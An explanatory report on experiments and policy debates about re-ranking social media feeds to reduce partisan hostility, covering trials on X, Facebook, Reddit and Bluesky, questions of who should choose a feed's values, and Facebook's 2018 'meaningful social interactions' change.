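*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports a ten-day experiment on X, run without the company's help. The 1,256 American participants installed a browser extension that reordered their "For You" feed before it reached the screen. A language model checked political posts for the eight antidemocratic attitudes that Jia and colleagues used, and the researchers counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of them.

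An earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), describes the design in detail. For three days the extension changed nothing, so that the researchers could measure a baseline. Over the next week it altered feeds in two parallel experiments, each with its own control group:

- In the demotion experiment (727 people), it moved hostile posts far down the feed. Participants saw 91% fewer of them than the control group did.
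- In the promotion experiment (529 people), it inserted hostile posts from other participants' feeds, which raised exposure by 23%.

The researchers put some questions in the feed, in coloured boxes that resembled posts, and asked other questions in a survey the day after the trial. All results below are differences from the control group on scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
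|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, day after the trial | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| Warmth towards the other party, in the feed | +3.24 | −2.56 |
| Anger, in the feed | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness, in the feed | −3.68 | +4.38 |

The trial was too small to estimate these effects precisely. The 95% confidence interval for warmth the day after demotion runs from 0.15 to 4.06 points, so the true effect could be negligible or nearly twice the estimate. Democrats and Republicans responded similarly. Anger and sadness changed while people were reading, but the survey the following day found no significant difference in emotions.

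The results probably don't come from participants giving the answers they thought researchers wanted. About three-quarters said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience of X, and the rest guessed at changes it hadn't made.

The similar size of the two experiments' effects is harder to explain. Hostile posts made up about 10.6% of what participants saw during the baseline, so demotion removed almost ten posts from every hundred, while promotion added only two or three. Each added post may have had a stronger effect because the researchers chose posts that fitted the reader's own attitudes, whereas demotion also removed attacks on the reader's opponents by people the reader disliked or ignored. The intervals are so wide that the similarity could also be a coincidence. Either way, a platform can't work out from the trial how much warmth demoting half as many posts would produce.

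The result seems to conflict with the experiments on Facebook and Instagram, where neither a chronological feed nor fewer like-minded sources changed affective polarization. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, offered a way to reconcile them in Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation*. The earlier experiments changed the order of posts or the political mix of sources, which can still leave a feed full of insults, while this one targeted animosity directly.

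Quattrociocchi also warned against generalising from the most heated phase of an election. All the participants used X in a desktop browser, and the researchers excluded the quarter of applicants whose feeds contained less than 5% political posts. Those feeds would have contained very little to demote.

### Five rankers over six months

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge tested whether such effects hold up for longer and on other platforms. From September 2024 to February 2025, Stray and colleagues used a browser extension to change people's feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X at the same time. They assigned two in seven participants to the platforms' usual ranking and one in seven to each of five new rankers:

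- Uprank Bridging moved up posts and comments that Google's classifiers rated highly for qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic used the same ratings but also moved down insults, attacks on people's identity and expressions of moral outrage.
- Diverse Approval replaced posts about political and social issues with others that a language model expected both parties to value. The model scored each post from 1 to 5 for the average Republican and the average Democrat, and a post needed at least 3 from each.
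- Challenging Stereotypes replaced the most political fifth of posts with ones that cut across party stereotypes, for instance because a liberal source took a conservative position. The new posts alternated between liberal and conservative leanings.
- Add News inserted posts from 95 credible news organisations with varied politics, matched to the person's interests, until news made up as much as 15% of the feed.

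Researchers proposed the last three rankers in a competition, and the organisers chose the first two themselves. Jigsaw, the Google unit that built the classifiers for those two, helped pay for the trial.

The first two rankers only reordered posts the platform had already selected, moving each one by an average of 30% of the list's length, or 15 places in a list of 50. The other three could show people posts that the platform would not have selected for them.

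Affective polarization fell by an average of 0.027 standard deviations across the five rankers. The measure combined feeling-thermometer ratings with how comfortable people were having friends in each party. On the thermometer alone, the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party shrank by 1.5 points. In the United States this gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year over the past four decades, so the drop equals about two and a half years of growth.

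That comparison makes the effect sound larger than it is. A randomly chosen person with a new feed would be less polarized than a randomly chosen person with the usual feed about 50.8% of the time, compared with 50% if the rankers had no effect.

Two rankers had significant effects on their own. Add News reduced polarization by 0.044 standard deviations, and Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic reduced it by 0.042. The estimates for the other three were also reductions, but were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The estimates were also too uncertain to show that any ranker was better than another, so they don't establish that promoting compassionate posts works only when insults are also demoted.

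Diverse Approval comes closest to favouring posts that both sides approve of, and it had no significant effect. But unlike Community Notes, it relied on a language model's predictions of what each party would like, and Stray and colleagues did not systematically check those predictions against the views of real Republicans and Democrats. The trial is therefore a weak test of bridging based on people's actual approval.

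The rankers increased people's trust in others by 1.7 points out of 100. They had no significant effect on well-being, empathy for the other party, support for partisan violence, or beliefs about how much the other party supports violence. Even Add News did not improve people's knowledge of the news. But the test was crude, because each survey only asked people to pick the true stories from five headlines, two of which the researchers had altered.

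Stray and colleagues compare their 1.5 points with the 2.11 points in the X experiment, but the X experiment measured only warmth towards the other party. The 1.5 points is a change in the gap between how warmly people feel towards the two parties, and part of it came from people cooling towards their own side. Warmth towards opponents therefore rose by less than 1.5 points. A party volunteer might reasonably think it isn't good for people to like their own party less.

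### How solid is the effect?

An effect this small could easily be due to chance. Stray and colleagues registered ten main outcomes before the trial. If the rankers did nothing and the outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one result being significant at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A strict correction for ten tests would require a p-value below 0.005. Stray and colleagues report the fall in polarization as significant at the 5% level, and the worse experiences and extra time on X as significant at the 1% level. The evidence that the rankers made social media slightly less pleasant is therefore statistically stronger than the evidence that they reduced polarization.

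Several facts make it less likely that this result was due to chance. The researchers said in advance that they would average the five rankers, and they had designed four of them to reduce polarization, so they didn't pick the outcome after seeing the results. The X experiment had also found an effect in the same direction. All five rankers had effects in that direction too, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because they share a control group. If that group happened to become more polarized during the election, every ranker would appear to reduce polarization.

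Many people also dropped out. Of the 17,095 who installed the extension, Stray and colleagues analysed the 9,386 who kept it for at least a week and answered at least one survey. Only 3,739 completed the final survey. People who left in the first week can't have distorted the comparison between rankers, because nobody's feed changed until at least 14 days after they signed up. People who left later could have distorted it if those who disliked their new feed were more likely to leave, but Stray and colleagues found no sign that dropout differed between groups.

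The losses matter more for judging whom the results describe. The participants were willing to let researchers record their feeds for months. They were relatively well educated, and 62% were Democrats or leaned Democratic. A feed that calms this group might irritate people who distrust researchers or mainstream news organisations, especially if it adds posts from those organisations.

In another respect, the trial probably understates the rankers' potential effect, because the extension worked only on desktop computers and people's phones kept showing the usual feeds. Participants had to do at least 30% of their social media use on a desktop. If the effect grows in proportion to the share of use that changes, and everyone was at that minimum, changing all of it would reduce polarization by 0.027 ÷ 0.3, or 0.09 standard deviations. Even this generous upper estimate is a small effect.

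### If everyone's feed changed

Stray and colleagues expect the rankers to have a larger effect if a platform uses them for everyone. People who become less hostile may share fewer hostile posts, which would improve their friends' feeds too. Authors would also have a reason to change what they write. For example, a senator's staff who find that attacks on opponents now reach half as many readers may try explaining a bill instead.

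No trial has measured this second effect, because each changed only some individuals' feeds and left authors' incentives as they were. Stray and colleagues cite research showing that authors do adapt to changes in ranking, so some response seems likely. But authors could learn to fool the classifiers, or move to a platform that still rewards anger. To measure the overall effect, a platform would have to change the ranking for entire communities, such as everyone in some countries but not others, and compare what people in the two groups wrote.

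It is also uncertain how long the effect would last. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, Stray points out that conversations, advertisements and quizzes designed to reduce polarization shift the thermometer by 5.4 points on average, but the effect wears off. A ranking change can continue indefinitely, and he calls its effects "permanent, and potentially compounding". Six months is long enough to suggest that the effect isn't just a reaction to something new, but not to show that it would keep growing.

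Some of the team are now building tools that will let people on Bluesky choose or create feeds of this kind. This would put the rankers into regular use, but it wouldn't show how they affect a whole population, because people who choose a feed designed to reduce hostility may be less hostile to begin with.

### Would less hostility protect democracy?

Researchers often study affective polarization because they fear its consequences. Stray and colleagues cite work linking it to political intolerance, weaker support for democratic norms and sometimes violence. They also acknowledge that other researchers, including the political scientists David Broockman, Joshua Kalla and Sean Westwood, find little evidence for such links. A voter can detest the other party and still accept its victory in a fair election. If that is typical, a platform could make people several points warmer towards their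 opponents without making democracy safer.

On the surface, the trial results fit this doubt. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge reduced polarization but not support for partisan violence, and none of the mock feeds that Jia and colleagues tested changed support for undemocratic practices.

But such small changes in polarization can't settle the question. If a one-standard-deviation increase in polarization raised support for violence by 0.3 standard deviations, which would be a strong link, the rankers' reduction of 0.027 would lower support for violence by only about 0.008. This trial was far too small to detect an effect of that size.

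Stray and colleagues give a different reason for their work, the usual one for bridging, which is to make political conflict more constructive. On this view, helping a Republican and a Democrat be friends has some value, whatever effect that has on elections. This is a more modest benefit than saving democracy, and a platform would have to weigh that smaller benefit against the costs.

### Beliefs as well as feelings

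A feed can also change what people think is true. In *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form* (2026), Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen tested this with a miniature social network. First, about 500 Americans voted on 72 short posts about six topics. Three topics were matters of opinion, such as whether religion has been good for humanity, and three were forecasts that could later be checked, such as whether July 2023 would be the hottest July on record.

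The researchers then showed each of about 1,000 other people three posts per topic, and asked for their beliefs before and after. They used five ways of choosing the posts:

- at random
- by total engagement, counting votes for and against
- by personalized engagement, which gave liberals the posts that liberals had upvoted most and conservatives the posts that conservatives had upvoted most
- by bridging, which favoured posts with the most even balance of liberal and conservative upvotes
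- by "intelligence", which gave people posts that the other side had upvoted and their own side had skipped, in case these contained inconvenient facts

The researchers compared the feeds by repeatedly drawing groups of 100 people from those who had seen each one. The percentages below, from an earlier version of the paper (Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen, 2024), show how often a group did better than a group with another feed, so 50% means no difference. Consensus means that opinions moved closer together, and accuracy refers to the group's average forecast.

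| Compared with | Bridging feed, on consensus | Intelligence feed, on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized engagement | 65% | 60% |
| Total engagement | 38% | 17% |
| Random posts | 35% | 67% |
| Bridging | – | 57% |
| Intelligence | 33% | – |

Bridging produced more consensus than personalized engagement, but less than picking posts at random. This may be partly because the researchers' rule ranked posts only by the balance of upvotes, so a post with five upvotes from liberals and five from conservatives would outrank one with 150 and 120. Such a rule can promote posts that neither side finds persuasive.

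The accuracy results depend on just three forecasts, so a feed could have done well by luck. The feed ranked by total engagement did best, although its readers found their posts less civil than readers of any other feed did. Perhaps the posts that drew the most votes happened to support the right answer.

The feed ranked by personalized engagement, the rule most like those of commercial platforms, did worse than every other feed on both consensus and accuracy. Yet people rated its posts the most insightful and gave them the most upvotes. A platform that ranked posts by how insightful users said they were could therefore end up promoting the feed that misled them most.

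### What the platform loses

If people prefer a feed that makes their beliefs less accurate, a platform may lose users by replacing it. Philipp Lorenz-Spreen acknowledges in *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (Max Planck Institute for Human Development, 2026) that a better algorithm has little value if users just leave.

The two versions of Piccardi's paper appear to differ on whether changing the ranking affects engagement. The 2024 version reported no significant effect on daily sessions, time spent, likes or reposts. In the published version, people who saw less hostility spent slightly less time on X and liked fewer posts, according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*.

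The figures in the earlier version are compatible with such a loss. Participants liked 4.15% of the posts they saw when the extension moved hostile ones down, compared with 4.96% in the control group. A platform would notice a drop of about a sixth, but the trial was too small to distinguish it from chance. The finding of "no significant effect" therefore didn't rule out a loss, and the published result suggests there was one.

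The Prosocial Ranking Challenge had more mixed results. On average, its rankers reduced active time by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, but increased it by 0.32 on X. The exception was Diverse Approval, which reduced time on X and had no significant effect on Facebook or Reddit. Stray says the team doesn't know why the platforms differed.

These changes amount to between 12 and 22 seconds a day, which may still matter to a company. For someone who spends 20 minutes a day on Facebook, losing 22 seconds is a cut of almost 2%.

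Demoting hostile posts reduced time spent on X in one of the two trials there, while most of the new rankers increased it in the other. The first trial lasted a week and mainly demoted posts. The second lasted six months and also promoted or added posts that people might like. The effects of quality changes on use have reversed over time at both YouTube and Facebook, so the length of the trials could explain the difference, but nobody has tested this directly.

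In the trial on X, four fairly simple rankers appeared to hold people's attention for longer, and their effects on polarization, if any, were favourable. This suggests that X had not already found the best possible ranking for its business. If it had, any social benefit would have meant losing some engagement, as defenders of engagement ranking often assume. Facebook may have been closer to its best ranking, in which case it would have to give up some use. X has replaced its ranking system since the trial, so the same opportunity may no longer exist there.

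The time people spend on a feed is also an imperfect measure of what a platform earns. Advertisers pay for ads that people see and respond to, and the trials didn't measure revenue. A feed that people use for a few seconds less could still make money if they stay on the platform for more years, but finding out would take a longer trial.

### What users lose

The new rankers made social media slightly worse for the people using it. Stray and colleagues asked participants whether they had recently made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, had a negative experience or seen something bad for the world. The combined score fell by 0.038 standard deviations. Most of the decline came from two rankers, Add News (0.068) and Challenging Stereotypes (0.064).

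Both of these rankers added posts from accounts that people had not chosen to follow, sometimes in place of posts they might have valued. News can also be depressing, and Stray says the team never refined its rankers through user testing, as a company would. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic reduced polarization without a significant fall in the score. It only reordered the posts the platform had already selected, which makes it the most promising of the five for a platform that worries about annoying its users.

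The Bluesky experiment also suggests that changing the ranking doesn't have to make users worse off. Besides the engagement and chronological feeds, it tested a ranker that demoted toxic posts and people who post extremely often, and promoted constructive posts. Northwestern University reports that the ranker's users saw less toxicity than those with the engagement feed, and that they enjoyed Bluesky more after the election. They also judged more accurately how acceptable other people found toxic posts. However, Bluesky's users lean left, so the ranker had fewer arguments between the parties to deal with than it would on Facebook.

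A trial that hid toxic posts altogether gives more reason for concern. *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) followed 664 desktop users of Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks. For some of them, a browser extension hid every post and comment that a classifier predicted at least a third of readers would call toxic. Symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 standard deviations in this group, and the share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. Hiding the same amount of harmless content at random had no such effect, so seeing less content doesn't explain the rise.

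The most likely explanation for the harm is loneliness, which increased by 0.34 standard deviations. People can learn what is happening to their friends and relatives, and what they care about, even from rude or angry posts. The harm was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from peers, as opposed to celebrities and organisations, and it was close to zero for people who mainly used Reddit, where communities form around topics. Most of the toxic political posts that the extension hid came from the user's own side, so people may also have lost contact with their allies.

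This is one trial with a modest number of participants, and it seems to conflict with the X experiment, where people felt less angry and sad while reading a feed with fewer hostile posts. But that experiment lasted only a week and measured passing emotions, so the results could both be true, since someone may feel calmer during each visit and still become lonelier over six weeks.

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge found no effect on well-being, perhaps because only one of its rankers specifically demoted toxic posts and none hid them all. But demoting posts may be no safer than hiding them, since demotion kept most hostile posts out of view in the X experiment. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest labelling toxic posts and letting people decide whether to open them, or treating posts from peers more leniently than those from influencers and institutions. A ranking could do the latter by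 penalizing hostile posts less when they come from friends.

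## Who decides which values a feed should serve?

Whoever builds a ranker decides which hostility to hide and which to tolerate. In the field trials, researchers decided this for volunteers. On a working platform, the company could decide itself, leave the choice to each user, hand it to an independent institution, or follow the law.

### The company

Companies make most of these decisions now. They run the software, so they can test a change on a few users and reverse it, and people know whom to blame if it goes wrong. News editors similarly choose what goes on the front page without asking readers to vote. In their 2022 synthesis, Stray and colleagues cite several authors who think the designers of news recommenders have the same kind of editorial responsibility.

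A company can act quickly against hostile replies. In October 2025 Bluesky began putting replies that its software judged toxic, spammy, off-topic or in bad faith behind an extra click. It exempts replies from accounts the reader follows. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggested a similar leniency towards peers. Bluesky (2026) says that daily reports of anti-social behaviour fell by about 79% after the change. People can't report replies they never see, so the fall is better evidence that they saw fewer hostile replies than that users behaved better.

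Bluesky also asked its users for comments while it rewrote its rules in 2025. It received more than 14,000 submissions, roughly one for every 1,900 to 3,000 users, and the company decided what to do with the comments.

The main objection to letting a company decide is that it answers to its owners and advertisers, while users can do little except leave, which may mean losing their contacts. The company can also reverse its values without users' consent. In 2023 Meta said that amplifying political content was not a goal for Threads, according to Stanford HAI's *Tuning Our Algorithmic Amplifiers* (2023), but by early 2025 Meta was recommending political content again.

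### The user

No single feed setting suits everyone, because people have good reasons for wanting different things. Platforms usually demote misinformation, for example, and many users are glad of it. But Jahanbakhsh and colleagues cite research in which some people wanted to see the false stories their relatives were reading so that they could discuss the stories with them.

Meta says in *User Control* that it wants people to be "in charge" of the types of content they see. Its newest tools let people edit the topics behind their recommendations. Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025) describes one called Your Algorithm, which started with short videos in December 2025 and reached the main feed in June 2026. It uses AI to summarise a person's inferred interests, and the person can type in topics to see more or less of.

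Facebook has a similar tool, which gives a newly added interest extra weight for a limited period, according to Hutchinson (2026) in *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls*. On Threads, people choose whether a request lasts one, three or seven days, as Сизов (2026) explains in *Наступний крок еволюції соціальних мереж* ("The next step in the evolution of social networks").

Choosing topics is not the same as choosing values. A post about football may invite friends to watch a match together or just report the score, so asking for more football doesn't show whether someone wants company or information. Instagram's tool also doesn't let people ask for more posts from accounts they follow, according to Bell (2026) in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*.

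Commentators disagree about whether such tools serve the company's interests. Ammon News' *Social media's next evolution* (2026) describes them as a way to boost engagement, but Social Media Today's *instagram extends your algorithm to the main feed* calls Your Algorithm a risk for Meta because AI recommendations drive Meta's engagement growth. Both could be right, since someone who asks for more baseball will probably scroll for longer, while someone who asks only for friends' posts will soon run out of them.

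Most people probably won't use the new tools much, since few use older ones such as hiding a post. Stray and colleagues report that many people don't know the controls exist, can't tell what they do, or see no point in them. Instagram gives no usage figures in its announcement.

Low use also makes a control harder to build. When Facebook added "Show More" and "Show Less" buttons, its engineers had less data to learn from than they had with likes, which supply billions of examples, according to Meta (2022). If 3% of users adjust their settings, the company's default still determines the feeds of the other 97%. Stanford HAI therefore argues that user control doesn't remove the need for a fair way to choose the defaults.

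A control can also please people without working. In one experiment that Stray and colleagues cite, people reported higher satisfaction when they had controls, even though the controls had random effects. In another, people could adjust how varied their feed was, but the variety they perceived did not correlate with its actual variety.

Satisfaction surveys therefore can't show that a control works, but blind tests can. In one such test, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues asked people to pick out the feed they had set with value sliders. A platform could also show people the effect of a new setting by highlighting the posts it would add or remove.

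### Choosing somebody else's ranking

People who don't want to adjust sliders could choose a ranking made by someone they trust. Researchers call independent services that provide these rankings "middleware". Supporters hope that civil rights groups, news organisations and parents' groups could each offer a feed that reflects their values. They also hope that governments would find it harder to suppress speech if no single company controlled what people saw.

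Bluesky has offered such a choice since 2023. When a user opens a custom feed, Bluesky sends the user's identifier to software run by or for the feed's creator, and the software returns a ranked list of posts. *Paper Skygest* (2026) describes one such feed, which provides personalized academic recommendations and spread as users recommended it to others.

For *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice*, Zhou, Wang and Zhang (2026) interviewed 24 feed creators and two developers of feed-building tools. One creator runs a news feed restricted to vetted organisations. Another promotes art by people with few followers and bans AI-generated images. A third lets anyone add a post to the feed by replying to the post with a keyword.

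The researchers also collected data on 88,302 custom feeds. Bluesky's public data don't show who views or pins a feed, so they used likes as a proxy for subscribers. About 44% of the feeds had no likes. The table covers the other 49,069, which had a median of 3 likes.

| Likes | Share of feeds with at least one like |
|---|---|
| 1–10 | 77.0% |
| 11–100 | 20.2% |
| 101–1,000 | 2.5% |
| More than 1,000 | 0.2% (121 feeds) |

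The feeds had 1.32 million likes in total. Even if each like came from a different account, only 4% of the 33 million accounts the researchers found would have liked a feed. More people may use feeds without liking them, but a few popular feeds clearly dominate.

These feeds depend on unpaid hobbyists, who often pay the costs themselves. They get little feedback or data on how people respond, and most lack the technical skills to do more than match keywords. They also rely on a handful of tools, one of which hosted 85% of all custom feeds in 2024. Middleware has therefore moved some power from the platform to a few toolmakers. It also spreads personal data more widely, since each feed a person opens can let another outsider know that they opened it.

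### Institutions and citizens' panels

A public broadcaster has a mission other than profit, and it can design its recommender to serve that mission. Sweden's public broadcaster asks editors to rate each story for importance, public service value and lifespan. A recommender could use such ratings to rank an investigation above celebrity gossip and keep it there for days, while dropping a traffic report after an hour.

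The broadcaster still has to translate its mission into numbers. Stray and colleagues list four democratic goals that diversity in news might serve: consumer choice, civic participation, tolerance of other views, and challenging the status quo. Engineers often measure diversity by how dissimilar the articles are. Reports on ten different sports would score well on that measure and might give readers a good choice, but would do nothing for political tolerance. The broadcaster would have to count viewpoints to measure progress toward tolerance. It might count how often people who rarely appear in the news get to speak if it wanted to challenge the status quo.

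Editors can rate their own stories, but not the millions of posts that strangers upload to a social network. Editors are also unelected, and a government that funds a broadcaster may try to influence it.

Stray and colleagues consulted a wider group through the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit with about 100 member organisations from industry, universities, civil society and the media. They drew an initial list of values from sources including AI ethics documents, BBC research with users, and African philosophical traditions that emphasise bonds between people. About 40 people from the Partnership chose a type of recommender, such as social media or news, and rated how important each value was for it. They then discussed the values in small groups, and the researchers revised the list.

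That process produced a useful list but gave nobody authority to impose it. The participants all had a professional interest in recommender systems, and some worked in the industry. They did not identify environmental sustainability or tradition as particularly relevant, though a group of farmers or clergy might have disagreed. Stray and colleagues say that they weren't looking for universal values and that the importance of these two varies between cultures.

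A panel can include the people a system affects. In one project, software matched surplus supermarket food with volunteer drivers and food banks, and representatives of the groups involved helped define its ranking. Aviv Ovadya, who helped propose bridging, has suggested using citizens' assemblies for platform decisions. Their members are usually chosen by lot and hear evidence before they decide. However, the food project served a small group with a common purpose, which a large platform's users don't have.

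Even a fair panel needs a rule for combining its members' views. Suppose 100 people set λ, the weight on the civic label in the earlier three-post example. Sixty want 0, which ranks the angry post first, the friend's news second and the article last. Forty want 0.5, which ranks the article first, the friend's news second and the angry post last. Majority rule gives 0 and ignores the minority. Averaging gives 0.2, which ranks the angry post first, the article second and the friend's news last, even though both groups' choices put the friend's news second.

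A panel could avoid that result by comparing whole feeds instead of voting on weights. It would also need limits on what a majority may do to a minority. Stanford HAI suggests combining democratic participation with a bill of rights.

### The state

A feed can affect people who never open it, for instance by influencing an election. These people can't adjust its settings or close an account, but they can vote for a government. A law can also bind every company at once, so a platform that gives up some engagement for safety needn't lose users to a competitor that doesn't. According to Stray and colleagues, one German law already places certain obligations on platforms regarding the diversity of content.

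The main fear is censorship. Software that demotes antidemocratic posts would work just as well for a government that called its critics antidemocratic. China already has rules requiring recommenders to promote officially approved values. In the United States, free-speech law may prevent the government from choosing a feed's values.

Laws can also burden small companies more than large ones. When Mississippi's age-check law took effect in August 2025, Bluesky had not built a way to comply and blocked the whole state. It let adults back in by December.

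A government could avoid choosing most values itself by requiring companies to disclose theirs and give users alternatives. Stanford HAI considers making the values explicit an important first step, because people can then argue about them. Requiring disclosure and alternatives is a safer role for the state than writing the ranking formula, but it doesn't help people who would choose a feed that harms them.

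### When a user asks for dieting videos

Stray and colleagues ask whether a platform should show a woman the dieting videos she requests if her behaviour there suggests that she has an eating disorder and research shows that such videos make people with her condition worse.

If users decide, she gets the videos she asked for. But the illness may be driving her request, and following it would then serve her impulses more than her considered wishes. She might welcome a control that let her set a lasting limit during a better week and made that limit slow to undo. On Threads, though, a request would expire after seven days at most.

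If the company decides, it can quietly show fewer recipes to a user with an eating disorder. To do so, it has to infer her illness from her behaviour, which invades her privacy and will often produce the wrong answer. Suppose 2% of a million users have an eating disorder, and the software detects 90% of them but also flags 5% of everyone else. It would flag 18,000 people who have a disorder and 49,000 who don't. A healthy runner might hardly notice seeing fewer recipes. But the company would also hold a list of 67,000 people it suspects of having an eating disorder, and a seller of diet pills might pay to reach them.

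An institution could ask clinicians and people who have recovered from an eating disorder to agree on a rule in advance, such as a maximum share of dieting videos in any feed. They would know more about the illness than most engineers, but they might give too little weight to people who enjoy the videos safely. The state could make the rule compulsory. The case for doing so is strongest for children, whose choices the law already restricts in other areas.

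A limit on potentially unhealthy content that applies to everybody doesn't require diagnosing anyone. Stray and colleagues describe a method that finds the users whose recommendations contain the largest share of such content, then penalises the ranking based on that group's average share. If the most exposed 5% of users have feeds in which 40 of every 100 videos are about dieting, the software can reduce the penalty most by showing those users fewer dieting videos. In the study they cite, this lowered both the average share and the share in the worst cases.

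The woman could still search for dieting videos, but the platform wouldn't add dozens more that she hadn't asked for. That seems the most defensible response, because it protects her without labelling her as ill. It still overrides her wishes to some extent, and a nutritionist who wants a feed full of dieting videos would have to search for them too.

### Is it manipulation to make people less hostile?

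Someone who accepts a limit on dieting videos may still object to a feed designed to change how people feel about their political opponents. Stray and colleagues use "manipulation" to mean unwanted changes in attitudes or behaviour, even unintended ones. A feed that reduces hostility could count as manipulation by this definition. Most participants in the ten-day trial on X didn't notice the change, and ordinary users, unlike them, wouldn't have signed a consent form.

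Defenders of value-based ranking reply that engagement ranking already steers people. X's algorithm moved some users' political opinions in a conservative direction without anyone asking them. Several simulations have found that software optimized for engagement can shift its users' preferences. The risk may be greater with reinforcement learning, in which software learns from the longer-term results of its choices, because it might learn that predictable people are easier to keep engaged. The evidence from real platforms is mixed.

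This reply shows that a platform can't avoid influencing people, but it doesn't justify every kind of influence. If a platform announces that it demotes insults and lets people turn this off, they know that it changes what they read. Another platform might measure how warmly people feel towards a party and train its software to increase that warmth by any means. The software could do so by hiding accurate reports of the party's corruption. That would deceive people in a way that openly demoting insults does not, even if both made them two points warmer.

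An off switch is weak evidence of consent when few people open the settings, and the placebo experiment suggests that controls can reassure people without giving them real power. A notice in the feed would do more. Instagram already labels posts it recommends because of a topic in Your Algorithm, and a platform could label a reordered feed the same way.

### Would people shut themselves in?

If users choose the values, they have less reason to complain of manipulation, but they may build feeds that only confirm what they already believe. In a simulation by Milli and colleagues, ranking by what people said they wanted mostly removed tweets from the other political side, which gives some reason to worry.

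Existing recommender systems seem to narrow what people see less than critics feared. Stray and colleagues cite research in which personalized news was no less diverse than news chosen by human editors. In another study, Twitter's engagement ranking showed people less politically extreme material than a chronological feed did. When people in Bosnia and Herzegovina stopped using social media for two weeks, one measure of ethnic polarization rose. The effect depended on the ethnic mix of their offline contacts, which suggests that social media had given some of them contact with other groups that they lacked in daily life.

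None of these studies tested feeds ranked by personal values, so they can't rule out the danger. Values cut across party lines to some extent, so a user who asks for more caring might see both a church's food drive and a trade union's strike fund, whose organisers may vote for different parties. But a user who sets tradition to −1 would rarely see a post that defends it, and might come to think that nobody has a good argument for it.

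A platform could keep part of each feed outside the user's settings, for example by filling one in ten slots with well-regarded posts that the settings would have excluded. Users would then see some views they hadn't asked for, but someone else would have to choose those posts.

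## Why is it hard to change a recommender that is already running?

Once somebody has chosen the values a feed should serve, engineers usually have to add them to software that already ranks posts for millions of people. Such a change to a system's objective or design is called a retrofit. Facebook made one of the largest in January 2018, when it reorganised its News Feed around "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Outsiders know an unusual amount about it because Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed more than 1,300 internal documents in 2021.

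### Facebook's turn to meaningful interactions

In *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri (2018) explained that Facebook would favour posts that friends were likely to discuss and show fewer from publishers and businesses. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said the change would strengthen bonds between people and improve their well-being, and that he expected them to spend less time on the site. The company also had a commercial motive. In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) report that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and that staff feared people might eventually stop using Facebook.

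Facebook had just over a month to decide how much each interaction should count, according to Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*. It surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which interactions they found meaningful, and used experiments to estimate how extra likes and comments affected how much people posted. The main values at launch were:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
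| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment was significant if it contained at least about five different words, whatever those words were. Facebook multiplied the points by 0.5 if the two people only shared a group and by 0.3 if they were strangers, so a significant comment from a stranger earned 9 points instead of 30. If a friend's like counted in full, 12 such comments in an argument between strangers (108 points) outweighed 100 likes from friends.

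People in the surveys had said that who they interacted with mattered more to them than the type of interaction. But the points varied by a factor of 30 between types of interaction and by only about three between friends and strangers.

The change slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. According to one internal memo, users also found posts shared by close connections more meaningful and trustworthy than those from distant acquaintances. But in repeated surveys in summer 2018, many users said their feeds had got worse.

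That autumn Jonah Peretti, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that its most divisive posts were doing best. One post, about things white people are supposedly guilty of saying, had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people arguing about race. Facebook's data scientists found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. In another analysis, links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative, and the same was true of other popular publishers.

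Political parties told Facebook that they had changed what they posted. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50% to 80% negative because of the new ranking. Spanish parties said that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints in Taiwan and India.

These accounts are not proof, because a party that attacks its opponents has a reason to blame the algorithm. The click data aren't proof either, because people might click on arguments under any ranking. But publishers and parties in several countries independently described the same incentive, and it follows from a formula that gives 30 points to a long insult.

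Facebook replied in a staff memo, *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, that polarization in the United States began rising decades before social media, and that polarizing content also circulates on messaging apps with no ranking. This is a good argument against treating Facebook as the main cause of polarization, but it doesn't answer the narrower complaint that the new ranking rewarded hostile posts.

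### Which corrections Facebook accepted

Facebook's integrity staff, who worked to reduce harmful content, focused on a part of the formula called "downstream MSI". It raised a post's score if a model predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it. Reducing this part's influence on political and health posts cut the spread of false content in early tests, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020.

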